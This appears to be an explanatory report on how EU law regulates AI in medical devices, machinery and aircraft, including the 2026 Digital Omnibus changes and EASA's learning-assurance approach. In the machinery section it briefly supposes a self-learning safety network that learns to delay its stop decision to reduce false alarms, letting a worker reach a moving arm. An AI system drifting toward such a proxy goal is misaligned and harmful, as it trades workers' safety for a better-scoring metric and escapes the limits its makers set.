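| Information (Art. 13) | Instructions on purpose and limits | Help with interpreting outputs | An MDR "user" can be a patient, but an AI Act "deployer" cannot be someone using the system privately |
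| Human oversight (Art. 14) | Design for safe use | Means for people to supervise and intervene | Hard to apply to a product designed to work without a doctor |
| Accuracy and security (Art. 15) | Proof of performance, protection against attack | Defences against AI-specific attacks, such as poisoned training data | Good technical scores need not mean a clinical benefit |
| Updates (Art. 43) | Control of changes after certification | A new assessment after a "substantial modification" | The two laws define the changes that matter separately |
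| Monitoring (Art. 72) | A system for collecting data after sale | Attention to interactions with other AI, and monitoring by hospitals | Little, since one plan can serve both laws |
| Incidents (Art. 73) | Reports of serious incidents | Reports of breaches of fundamental-rights law | One event may need reports to two authorities |

The two laws overlap only partly on incident reporting. Article 73 of the AI Act has an exception for medical devices, whose makers report under the Act only when an incident breaches EU rules that protect fundamental rights. If ChestLink missed a collapsed lung and the patient suffered serious harm, the maker would report it through MDR vigilance. If ChestLink missed disease far more often in one ethnic group, the maker might have to report that under both laws.

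### Oversight of a product with no overseer

ChestLink is useful because no radiologist checks the images it clears. The Medical Device Coordination Group says human oversight under Article 14 should match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. It does not read the article as requiring a doctor to approve every output, a requirement that would in effect ban ChestLink. In one of its examples, the software of a highly autonomous surgical robot should not let a person interrupt a critical part of the operation, because intervening would be dangerous.

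For ChestLink, this probably means overseeing the service as a whole rather than checking each report. A radiologist could review a sample of cleared images every week, any doctor could ask for a human reading, and a named person could switch the software off if the sample showed too many errors. The maker would have to build in these options and explain them, and the hospital would have to assign someone to use them.

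If a patient later developed cancer, the hospital could use the automatic logs required by Article 12 to find out which version of the software had cleared the X-ray and what confidence score it had given, provided the logs recorded both. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but a missed tumour can take years to come to light, so a maker that wants useful logs will have to keep them much longer.

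### What the notified body can ask for

According to the Medical Device Coordination Group, the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the MDR procedure, so a device maker does not need a separate certification under the AI Act. The MDR's sampling rules still apply, so for Class IIb the body examines at least one representative device from each generic group before it issues a certificate.

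Even so, the AI Act gives notified bodies considerable powers. BSI (2025), itself a notified body, told manufacturers in a webinar that it could access training, validation and test data if the assessment required it, and run its own tests if the technical file did not clearly show compliance. If tests and audits were still insufficient, it could examine the source code. An assessor could therefore run ChestLink on X-rays that Oxipit did not choose, which would check the company's claims better than reading its reports.

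Updates are more complicated. A maker that retrains a certified model has to determine whether the MDR requires its notified body to review the change and whether the change is a substantial modification under the AI Act. The AI Act exempts changes that the notified body assessed in advance, and the Medical Device Coordination Group says these should not count as changes to the certified device under the MDR either. That reading is generous, since the MDR has no procedure of its own for approving planned changes in advance. The group also discusses this exemption only for systems that continue to learn in use, but most makers retrain a locked model and then release it. The group expects later EU guidance to build on work by an international forum of device regulators.

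### Annex I, Sections A and B

How much of the AI Act applies to a product depends on Annex I, which lists the product laws that can make an AI system high-risk and divides them into two sections.

Section A now contains eleven laws on products such as toys, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment and medical devices. For high-risk AI in these products, the AI Act applies directly alongside the sector's own law. ChestLink's maker will therefore have to comply with Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act as well as the MDR.

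Section B covers cars, trains, ships, aircraft and some other products. AI in these products can still be classed as high-risk, but almost none of the AI Act's duties apply to it directly. Instead, the Act amends the sector laws so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new detailed rules under them. Carmakers and aircraft makers then comply only with their sector's rules.

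Moving a product from Section A to Section B is therefore not quite the same as exempting it, because the protection continues if the Commission writes equivalent rules for the sector and they apply in time. Until then, the product is classed as high-risk but its maker has few AI duties. The phrase "take into account" also lets the Commission write weaker or different rules.

### What changed in July 2026

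The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, in November 2025, when standards and national authorities were late and the duties for high-risk systems were approaching. Parliament adopted its changes to the package on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. One change would have abolished Section A and moved its laws to Section B, as Instituto Pedro Nunes' *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI* explains.

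That change was dropped in the negotiations with the member states. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the compromise of 7 May kept medical devices in Section A, despite lobbying by MedTech Europe and the German association BVMed. The European Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, far more than in March.

The result is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July. Its main dates for a product like ChestLink are these:

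| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on fitting AI Act duties into existing sector procedures |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission acts limiting duplicated duties |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for guidance and a template for the monitoring plan |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
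| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products, a year later than before |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

To reduce duplicated duties, a new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where a Section A law gives equal or better protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. The technical file requirement is an obvious candidate, because the MDR already requires a detailed file. Article 10 would be harder to limit, since the Medical Device Coordination Group says that the device laws do not explicitly address AI-specific risks. The power does not cover Articles 72 and 73, so the Commission cannot use it to remove overlaps in monitoring and incident reports.

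The timetable is also tight. Parliament or the Council can object to such an act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. If the Commission finished right at its deadline, companies might not learn until February 2028 which duties would apply to them that August.

The European Parliament and Council also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only provides convenience or improves performance does not count as one unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A feature that shortens scanner preparation could therefore fall outside the high-risk category. ChestLink remains high-risk because it is itself the product.

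Companies may already process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias in high-risk systems, if no other data would do and strict safeguards are in place. Another amendment extends this permission to deployers, the organisations that use the systems. A hospital could therefore check whether ChestLink misses more disease in some groups of its own patients, though it has no duty to do so.

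### Products already on sale

The change to the rules for older products may matter most to ChestLink. In 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group said that the AI Act's starting date applied to each unit of a product, so a copy sold after that date would have had to comply even if the same software had been on the market for years.

The European Parliament and Council rejected that reading. They explain in the introductory part of the new regulation that the deciding date is when the first unit of a type and model went on sale. Later units of the same model can still be sold without extra AI certification as long as the design stays unchanged. Oxipit put ChestLink on the market years before August 2028, so the version on sale before that date could stay outside the high-risk duties until Oxipit significantly changes the design.

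This spares companies from recertifying products with a long record of safe use, but it also gives them a reason to avoid improvements. Retraining ChestLink on data from more varied patients might make it safer, but if the change is significant, all the AI Act's duties would apply. A company could reasonably decide to leave an adequate model alone, even as scanners and patients change.

However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nothing has changed. Many European hospitals are public. If they count as public authorities here, a product sold to them could rely on the exemption for only two years.

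### Another reform on the way

Less than a month after presenting the omnibus, the Commission published a separate proposal to simplify the MDR and the regulation on laboratory tests. The proposal would move devices to Section B. According to Taylor Wessing, the aim is to make the device rules the main framework, apply the AI Act only to a limited extent, and have notified bodies check AI requirements within the ordinary assessment.

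The proposal covers much more than AI. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* lists looser classification for certain devices, an end to fixed five-year recertification, special routes for breakthrough products and more predictable timelines at notified bodies. Looser classification could also reduce the AI Act's reach. If a program dropped from Class IIa to Class I and no longer needed a notified body, it would stop being high-risk under Article 6(1), even if devices stayed in Section A.

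Parliament's public health committee has adopted its position, which keeps most of the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Parliament and the Council must agree on a text before the law changes, so devices were still in Section A in early December.

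Manufacturers therefore have to prepare for duties that may never apply to them in their present form. The Commission must decide by August 2027 which AI Act duties to limit for products in Section A, even though its own proposal would take medical devices out of that section.

### Late standards and busy assessors

Without a harmonised standard, a company has to persuade its notified body that, for example, its training data are "sufficiently representative", and another notified body may judge the same data differently. The European standards organisations have been working on standards for data, bias and quality management under the AI Act, but too slowly to meet the original timetable. The European Parliament and Council gave this delay as one of the main reasons for moving the dates.

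They also told the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and a sector's law together. A combined standard could save device makers a lot of work, but it is supposed to build on harmonised standards for the AI Act, which have to exist first. It seems optimistic to expect both by August 2028.

Notified bodies have a similar problem, and they were already a bottleneck before the AI requirements arrived. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, reports that an evaluation of the device rules found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks, uncertainty for companies and delays in patients' access to devices. A body that assesses AI devices will also need people who can examine a training set or test a neural network, and other industries want to hire them too.

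To prove its competence, a notified body applies for designation under a list of codes. To assess ChestLink, it would need the code for medical devices and the code for AI that processes images and video. The new regulation lets a body submit a single application under both laws, but only where the sector's law provides for that procedure.

A transitional rule lets existing notified bodies for medical devices assess AI requirements before they have the new designation, if their competence was assessed as part of their earlier approval. According to the regulation's introduction, this power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the AI duties begin. The article itself only requires the bodies to apply for designation by 28 January 2028. If authorities follow the introduction and process applications slowly, some manufacturers' usual notified bodies could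 be unable to assess their AI in 2028.

### The case for a single route

The industry mainly argues that nobody can judge the risk of medical AI apart from the device it belongs to. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, the trade association MedTech Europe gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Its maker must already demonstrate clinical validity, manage safety throughout the product's life and monitor the product after sale. MedTech Europe argues that a separate procedure for the AI would repeat this work without adding any meaningful check on patient safety, and says the same of glucose monitors that use AI.

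This overstates the law. The AI Act folds its requirements into the MDR assessment, and the maker can keep one technical file and one quality system, which the Medical Device Coordination Group strongly encourages. But companies can still face duplication in practice. Their notified body needs a second designation, they have to judge each update under two definitions, and they may have to answer to different authorities about the same product. These burdens are heaviest for a small company with one product, which has to learn both laws before it earns anything.

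Delay also harms patients. If ChestLink can safely clear a quarter of a clinic's X-rays, radiologists have more time for people who are ill, and each month spent waiting for an assessor postpones that benefit. Waiting also delays updates that correct known weaknesses. The device rules alone have already produced bottlenecks, so adding requirements that the same notified bodies must check could lengthen the queue, even if every requirement is sensible.

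There is also a good argument that judging accuracy takes clinical expertise. Whether a sensitivity of 99.8% is high enough depends on which diseases the software misses, how quickly they progress and what would have happened to the patient otherwise. A device reviewer with clinical advisers can make that judgement. A general AI standard that also covers lifts and toys can require the maker to measure accuracy, but it cannot set the level that a chest X-ray reader needs.

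MedTech Europe has asked for AI requirements to be put in the device laws rather than abolished. It says a move to Section B would not reduce oversight, but that depends on what lawmakers add to the MDR in exchange.

### The case for keeping the AI Act's duties

The campaign group Health Action International criticized Parliament's amendments on this point in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026). It warned that AI devices would keep the high-risk label but lose any meaningful duties that came with it. It did not believe that copying the AI Act's requirements into the device laws would make up for the loss.

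Its supporters can point to official guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which acknowledges that the MDR covers software risks but does not explicitly address those specific to AI. The European Parliament and Council include bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and a lack of transparency among these risks.

Bias is probably the best example, because a good overall result can hide it. Suppose, using invented figures, that ChestLink reads 1,000 abnormal X-rays, 50 of them from patients with an unusual body shape. It misses 3% of the X-rays from that group and 0.05% of the rest. On average it would miss about two of the 1,000, for an overall sensitivity of 99.8%, the same as in Finland. Yet patients in the small group would be 60 times as likely to have their disease missed. A company that reported only the average would not discover this difference.

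The MDR requires clinical evidence to suit the intended patients, and a careful notified body would ask about subgroups. Article 10 of the AI Act goes further and requires the company to examine its data for bias before it trains the model, when gaps are easier to fix. Lin and colleagues found that public FDA summaries rarely include demographic information, which gives some reason to want an explicit duty.

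Fundamental rights are another reason. The MDR mainly covers health and safety, so it is better suited to a missed tumour than to a system that treats people unequally without clearly injuring anyone. For ChestLink, safety and equal treatment largely overlap, because unequal accuracy is also a safety problem. They are easier to tell apart in software that ranks patients for scarce appointments, where every patient might eventually receive safe care but one group might regularly wait longer.

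Defenders of the horizontal law also want people to have the same basic protection in every sector. If each industry writes its own AI rules, protection may depend on how well that industry lobbies and how quickly its regulator works. This argument has force, but the AI Act already treats sectors differently. Cars and aircraft are in Section B, the European Parliament and Council have just moved machinery there, and hospitals' in-house software mostly falls outside the high-risk duties in either section.

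Both sides agree that a company should manage bias and monitor its model, and one assessment by one competent body is better than two. Moving medical devices to Section B could achieve this without much loss if the device rules imposed equivalent duties from the day the AI Act's duties stopped applying. The machinery transfer came with a deadline for writing such duties. Without a similar deadline for devices, patients would have to rely on the Commission to write them without a fixed date.

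Even if lawmakers copied the AI Act's duties for manufacturers faithfully into the medical device rules, they could leave out those for hospitals. The MDR places most of its duties on manufacturers, while the AI Act also requires deployers, such as hospitals, to monitor a high-risk system and tell the manufacturer when something appears to be wrong. The list of AI Act duties that the Commission is to carry over into the machinery rules covers manufacturers but omits the article on deployers. If lawmakers used the same list for medical devices, hospitals would lose the duty to monitor, even though they are the only places where anyone can reread the X-rays that ChestLink has cleared.

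## Machinery with AI safety functions

Lawmakers kept medical devices in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, but in July 2026 they moved machinery to Section B, where few of the Act's duties apply directly. In one example of an AI safety function, cameras monitor the floor around an unfenced factory robot, and a neural network stops the robot's arm when a person comes too close. The arm may hit someone the network fails to detect. Frequent false detections also cause problems, because they keep stopping production and give the factory a reason to bypass the network.

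On 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. Like the medical device rules, it sets essential requirements and leaves most technical detail to harmonised standards.

### Who assesses the vision system

Makers of most machines carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The exceptions are listed in the two parts of the Machinery Regulation's Annex I. Products in Part A always need assessment by a notified body. Two of its six entries concern AI: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in. Part B includes band-saws, metal presses and protective devices that detect people. Makers of Part B products can assess them alone only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements,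 as the Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) confirm.

The maker of a Part A product can choose between three procedures. The notified body can examine one type of the product, leaving the maker to ensure that later units match it. It can also approve the maker's whole quality system, or it can check each unit separately, which suits one-off machines. If the vision system is built into the robot, the body assesses only that system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). A robot maker that buys a certified vision system does not need another certificate just for installing it.

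The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A network that keeps learning on the factory floor is clearly covered, but many makers will lock theirs before sale. The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that a locked network counts too, because its behaviour came from learning. Intertek sells machinery and AI assessments, so it would gain from this reading, but the regulation's introduction offers some support. It cites data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity as reasons for outside assessment, and a locked network has at least the first two. But it also excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and only executes programmed functions. Intertek's reading fits the reasons for the rule better, but the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" favours covering only networks that keep learning after sale.

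The choice of reading has large consequences, which the table sets out on a literal reading of the two lists.

| Vision system | Sold separately | Built into the robot by its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evolving | Notified body | Notified body, for the vision system only |
| Locked, if that is not self-evolving | Maker alone with full harmonised standards, otherwise notified body | Maker alone |

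The bottom row is odd because Part B covers presence detectors sold as separate products, but neither part covers industrial robots. A robot maker could therefore build a locked network into its arm without a suitable standard or a notified body, while a company selling the same network as a separate detector would need one or the other.

The reading also affects how the AI Act applies, because AI in a product is high-risk only if the product needs outside assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give a vision system that stops a robot as an example of a safety component. The guidelines treat AI in both Part A and Part B as high-risk, even where a maker can avoid the notified body by following standards. But if a robot with a built-in locked network is in neither part, its AI is not high-risk, and the planned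 AI requirements for machinery would not cover it.

The Commission could settle the question in its guide to the regulation, which it planned to publish in the last quarter of 2026. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, reports that draft chapters dated 18 October are available. The Commission can also move a product from Part A to Part B. Part A is for products that pose a serious risk and meet a further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risks. If good standards for self-evolving systems appear, the case for compulsory outside assessment will weaken.

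### Changing behaviour

The maker must assess the risks of hazards it can foresee from the way the system is meant to evolve after sale. It must also set limits on the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A self-evolving robot must stay within its defined task and movement space and be correctable at any time.

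Suppose a worker walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second. The network takes 0.2 seconds to detect the worker and the arm takes another 0.5 seconds to stop, during which the worker covers 1.12 metres. The maker therefore sets the stopping distance at 1.2 metres. A network that keeps learning might begin to wait another 0.3 seconds before deciding, because this reduces false alarms. The worker would then cover 1.6 metres and reach the arm while it was still moving. The network is allowed to learn to recognise a new uniform, but not to delay its decision in this way.

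Other requirements suit conventional controls better than neural networks. Errors in the control logic "shall not lead to hazardous situations", but even a good detector sometimes misses people. If it misses one approach in 100,000, and workers approach each robot 50,000 times a year, a factory with 100 robots should expect about 50 misses a year. Many would injure nobody, especially if the robot has a second safeguard, such as a laser scanner. Under the regulation, the state of the art may put some objectives out of reach, and the design must then come as close to them as possible. The regulation sets no accuracy figure, so standards writers and notified bodies will have to decide how accurate a detector must be.

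The technical file has a similar weakness. Authorities can ask for the source code of safety software if they need it to check compliance, but the regulation defines source code as "understandable to humans", and the weights of a trained network are not. A more useful requirement is that the file for a robot with sensor-controlled safety functions must describe, "where appropriate", the system's capabilities, limitations, data, development and testing.

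A machine needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", but updates that the maker planned do not count as one. An unplanned update counts only if it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and the machine therefore needs either new guards or protective devices that change its safety controls, or measures to keep it stable or strong. Retraining that makes the network slightly worse at detecting crouching people might therefore not qualify, even though it increases the risk.

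### Logs and human supervision

Every machine must be able to identify its safety software and collect evidence of changes to it. Its control system must keep a log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after sale, for five years after each upload. Self-evolving systems must also record data on their safety decisions and keep it for one year. After an accident, an inspector could use these records to find out which version was running and whether the network had detected the worker. The regulation limits both sets of records to showing authorities that the machine complies, so they are not designed to help the maker spot a rise in near misses. If locked networks are not self-evolving, the one-year rule does not apply to them.

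The most detailed supervision rules cover only autonomous mobile machines, such as a driverless warehouse truck. A supervisor must be able to follow the truck remotely, receive warnings of danger, and stop it, restart it or send it to a safe position. The truck must not run if this supervisory function is off. A robot arm bolted to the floor is outside these rules, and nobody has to monitor how well its vision system is working. The arm will normally still need an emergency stop, and a self-evolving arm must, where relevant, communicate its planned actions in a way operators can understand.

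### What moved in July 2026

Before the change, the AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply to the robot's vision system alongside the Machinery Regulation. The European Parliament and Council left only these parts of the AI Act applying to high-risk AI in machines:

- Article 6(1), which determines whether the AI is high-risk.
- Article 60a, which lets member states allow tests in real-world conditions under national rules.
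- Articles 102 to 112, which mainly amend other laws, deal with older systems and provide for reviews.
- Articles 57 to 59, on supervised testing schemes called sandboxes, but only once machinery law has absorbed the high-risk requirements.

The Commission must replace the rest with delegated acts, which are detailed rules it writes under powers given by the legislature. These acts will add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation's list of essential requirements. They must reflect the AI Act's core requirements for high-risk systems, from risk management to cybersecurity, and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. They must provide a level of protection "consistent" with the AI Act's and apply by 2 August 2028. This instruction is firmer than the one for cars and aircraft, which has no deadline.

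To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to adopt the acts by early April 2028, because Parliament or the Council has two months to object to an act and can extend that by another two. Makers might then have only days between the end of the objection period and the start of their new duties.

Until then, the robot falls under the existing directive and, from January 2027, the Machinery Regulation's own rules on logs and changing behaviour. The move removes few requirements before August 2028, because the AI Act's duties for regulated products would not have started earlier.

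Until harmonised standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, a maker that follows the AI Act's standards is presumed to conform with the machinery requirements for high-risk AI. This helps only if the AI Act's standards, which are late, are ready in time. Nor does it help if the delegated acts are late, because there would be no new requirements to conform to. The AI Act's duties would not be reinstated for machinery in the meantime.

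### Who wanted the move

More than 50 European and national associations, led by DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for digital companies, signed a joint letter asking for the change. The Council had already supported a sectoral approach to machinery in its March 2026 negotiating position, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Parliament wanted to move every law in Section A, but the two institutions agreed only on machinery.

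DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement welcoming the deal, claims that the move ends "double conformity assessment" and saves a typical small or medium-sized firm up to 600,000 euros in its first year. Its source for the figure is a March 2025 report on AI standards by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, published by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute. The statement does not show the calculation or explain which costs are duplicated. The figure is also a maximum, so it says little about what a typical firm would save. Part of any saving will disappear when the Commission puts equivalent requirements into machinery law, since makers will again have to pay for documenting data, testing the network and monitoring it after sale.

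The claim about double assessment is also too strong, because the old arrangement did not require two certificates. Guidance from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, written before the move, let a machinery body check the AI Act's requirements itself, without a full designation under the Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that, after the move, a manufacturer should in principle not need a separate assessment under the Act.

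Health Action International warned that medical AI would keep the high-risk label but lose the duties that come with it. The same could happen to machinery if the Commission misses its deadline or writes weak rules.

### One procedure, unwritten requirements

The overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation gives the supporters a better argument than the 600,000 euros. Unlike the medical device rules, the Machinery Regulation already has requirements written for learning systems, so the two laws would have regulated some of the same things in different words. They define "safety component" and "substantial modification" differently and set different periods for keeping logs. About 98% of companies in the sector are small or medium-sized, and those that build AI safety functions would find one set of definitions easier to follow. Whether the single procedure reduces protection depends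 on how the Commission fills the gaps between the two laws.

| AI Act duty | What the Machinery Regulation already has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Risk assessment that covers foreseeable evolution | Little for physical injury |
| Data quality | A description of data and testing, where appropriate | Rules on representative data and a search for bias |
| Logs | Software versions for five years, some safety decisions for one | Clear coverage of locked networks |
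| Human oversight | Emergency stops, supervision of autonomous mobile machines | Oversight of AI in fixed machines |
| Accuracy | A general ban on errors that create hazards | A duty to measure and declare accuracy |
| Monitoring after sale | Sample tests and a complaints register, if appropriate or necessary | A planned system for collecting performance data |
| Incident reports | A duty to report risks from machines the maker believes do not comply | Reports of serious incidents whether or not the maker sees a fault |

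Data quality is probably the most important gap for the robot. If the training images mostly show standing adults in overalls, the network may miss someone kneeling to pick up a tool or using a wheelchair. A maker could find this problem while meeting the general duty to assess risks, but a specific duty to check the data makes it harder to overlook.

The requirements for monitoring and incident reports are the most awkward to transfer, because the Commission has to put them in an annex about designing and building machines, while a company reports accidents long after it has built the robot. The new requirements must also concern health and safety, so they may leave out some of the AI Act's protection of fundamental rights. For this robot, as for ChestLink, however, protecting health and safety largely overlaps with protecting fundamental rights.

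The Commission's list also omits the AI Act's duties for organisations that use high-risk AI, such as a factory's duty to inform workers before using it. Member states can still set their own rules to protect people who work with machines. But factory staff are usually the first to notice that the arm stops later than it used to, and the planned EU machinery requirements would not oblige their employer to tell the manufacturer.

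## Neural networks in aircraft

Aircraft are in Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, where machinery joined them in July 2026, so their AI requirements have to come from aviation law. Gaps in those requirements matter less than they do for a factory robot, because a maker cannot certify a flight system alone, and EASA in Europe or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States must approve the design first. The harder problem is that both agencies assess airborne software by a method that does not work for a trained network.

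### Why DO-178C does not fit

DO-178C requires engineers to trace code to written requirements, but the individual weights in a trained network can't be traced this way. Engineers must also measure how much of the code their tests run, which is called structural coverage. If no test runs a line, either a test is missing or the line does something the requirements don't call for.

A neural network passes this check too easily. Its code is a short routine that multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results, and every input runs through nearly the whole network. A single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace.

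### The limit of testing

The maker could instead run the system for long enough to measure how often it fails. Suppose failures occur at random, at a constant rate. If the true rate were exactly p per hour, the probability of seeing no failure in T hours would be e^(−pT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the maker needs a failure-free run so long that a system failing at rate p would have managed it at most 5% of the time:

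e^(−pT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p

The same rule gave the 3% limit after 100 patients in Utah's prescribing pilot. The table applies the rule to the usual targets for large aeroplanes. The assurance level, from A to D, determines how rigorously engineers must develop the software.

| Worst effect of a failure | Assurance level | Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
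| Catastrophic | A | 1 in a billion | 3 billion (340,000 years) |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| Minor | D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 (four months) |

The required hours can be added up across a fleet. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would reach the level C figure in about five weeks, the level B figure in ten years and the level A figure in a thousand years. One failure during that time would raise the required total from 3/p to about 4.7/p, and strictly speaking, any change to the weights restarts the count.

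A simulator could run three billion hours much faster, but the result would depend on how well the simulator matches real flying. The assumption of a constant failure rate is also doubtful for a network, because its failures depend on the situation, and a million uneventful hours over the ocean are little evidence of how it would perform at a crowded airport.

The same calculation applies to conventional software, so regulators rely on evidence of rigorous development instead. EASA is trying to define comparable evidence for machine learning.

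### A table too big for the aircraft

Collision avoidance illustrates EASA's method well. ACAS X is the planned successor to TCAS II, the system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A version for drones, ACAS Xu, also advises turns. The designers divided possible encounters into a huge number of states and used optimisation to score every advisory in each state. In flight, the system looks up the current state and issues the advisory with the highest score.

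The resulting table takes up hundreds of gigabytes in its raw form, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a paper from a team at the German Aerospace Center. Engineers shrank the table for turns by a factor of about 180, but it still exceeded 2 gigabytes, which is too big for a recent flight management computer with 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network trained on the table can reproduce most of it in far less space.

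### Authority and severity

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a 283-page concept paper from 2024, is the basis of the agency's method. It is not binding, but EASA can apply it to individual projects through special conditions. An applicant starts by classifying the system by how much authority it has:

- Level 1 systems assist a person, either in taking in information (1A) or in deciding what to do (1B).
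- Level 2 systems take decisions or actions automatically under human oversight, in cooperation (2A) or closer collaboration (2B) with people.
- Level 3 systems operate with little or no human involvement at the time. People can override a 3A system but not a 3B system.

There is also a Level 0 for software that processes information without influencing decisions. The collision-avoidance network would probably be Level 1 on an airliner, because the pilot flies the manoeuvre, but it would be Level 2 or 3 on a drone that turned by itself.

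A wrong advisory from the collision-avoidance network could steer two aircraft into each other, so the network would probably need assurance level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only networks at level C or below, and only those trained on labelled examples before use. EASA would therefore probably not approve the collision-avoidance network today, however little authority it had. It is still a useful example because its designers can specify the correct answer for every state in the table.

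The applicant must also define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the network must work. For a network that advises turns, this covers the other aircraft's distance, bearing and relative heading, both aircraft's speeds, the time to closest approach and the previous advisory. The German team used HCAS, a simplified open-source version with five advisories ranging from "strong left" to "strong right". HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, or about 118 knots. An airliner cruises at roughly four times that speed, so good results for this network would not apply to airliners at cruising speed.

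### Learning assurance

In 2021 EASA proposed shifting assurance towards the data and the learning process (Aviation Today, 2021), an approach it calls learning assurance. The applicant has to show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, that the model meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, and that the model will also work on inputs that were not in its training data. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V for the learning process, which makes a W.

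The work starts with data management. Engineers specify what the data must cover, check their accuracy and labels, and keep the training, validation and test sets separate. This is unusually easy for collision avoidance, because the table supplies a complete set of answers. For a camera system that guides a landing, engineers have to collect images of runways in haze, snow and low sun, and decide when they have enough.

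During training, the company records the data, settings and tools so that it can trace how each version of the model was produced. If it wants to argue that the model is sound because the training software is reliable, it must also qualify that software. EASA prefers that companies rely as little as possible on the training tools and concentrate on checking the fixed model.

Verifying the trained model means checking its accuracy on independent data, its stability when inputs change slightly, and its ability to generalise. For generalisation, EASA asks for a measurable bound on the model's performance on new data, which is probably the hardest requirement to meet. If a landing system makes no mistakes on a million randomly chosen runway images, its error rate could still be three in a million by the 3/p rule. At ten images a second during a five-minute approach, that rate would mean about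 one error every 110 approaches. Software can discard a single odd image, but glare from a low sun could cause errors on many images in a row.

Researchers have also tried to prove mathematically that networks have certain properties, such as always advising a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. An early tool, Reluplex, proved ten properties of ACAS Xu networks. However, *Bounding the Black Box* notes that the underlying problem is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every case quickly, and considers such proofs impractical for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. Proving ten properties also does not show that the network gives the right advisory in every other situation.

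Finally, engineers have to verify the model again after installing it on aircraft hardware. They train networks on powerful computers and may have to round the weights to fit them into avionics. If a network scores "weak left" at 0.5003 and "weak right" at 0.5001, a little rounding can reverse its advice. Once engineers have shown that the conversion preserved the model's performance, the ordinary software and hardware standards cover the remaining work.

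### Storing the network's mistakes

The German team's solution, called a Safety Net, stores the correct answer for every table entry the network gets wrong. The researchers found these entries by comparing the network's output with the whole table. If the network got 97% of a million entries right, the Safety Net would store the other 30,000. In flight, the software checks this list first and uses the network only if the current state is not on it.

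The best designs had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 nodes each, and their networks got at least 97% of the entries right. Together with the stored corrections, the networks took up almost a thousand times less space than the original table for turns and more than ten times less than the table for climbs and descents. The 3/p rule does not apply here, because the team checked every entry instead of a sample.

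The paper's "100% correct" claim applies only to the grid points the team checked, and a real aircraft will nearly always be between those points. An earlier study of Safety Nets divided part of the space into 304,000 boxes and used formal verification to check whether the network agreed with the table throughout each box. This gives a stronger guarantee, but the study covered only one value of the time to closest approach and one pair of speeds. The simplified tables are also up to 10,000 times smaller than those for the full ACAS X systems. Even a network that matches its table may give bad advice, because the quality of the advice depends on how realistically the table's designers modelled aircraft and pilots.

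### Pilots, explanations and monitoring

EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability. Engineers and accident investigators need to work out how the system produced an output, while pilots need to know enough to use the system properly. After a near miss, an investigator could replay the recorded inputs and see whether the advisory came from the network or the stored list. A pilot with seconds to react has no time to study how the network produced the advisory, and a clear instruction and a display of the other aircraft would probably help more.

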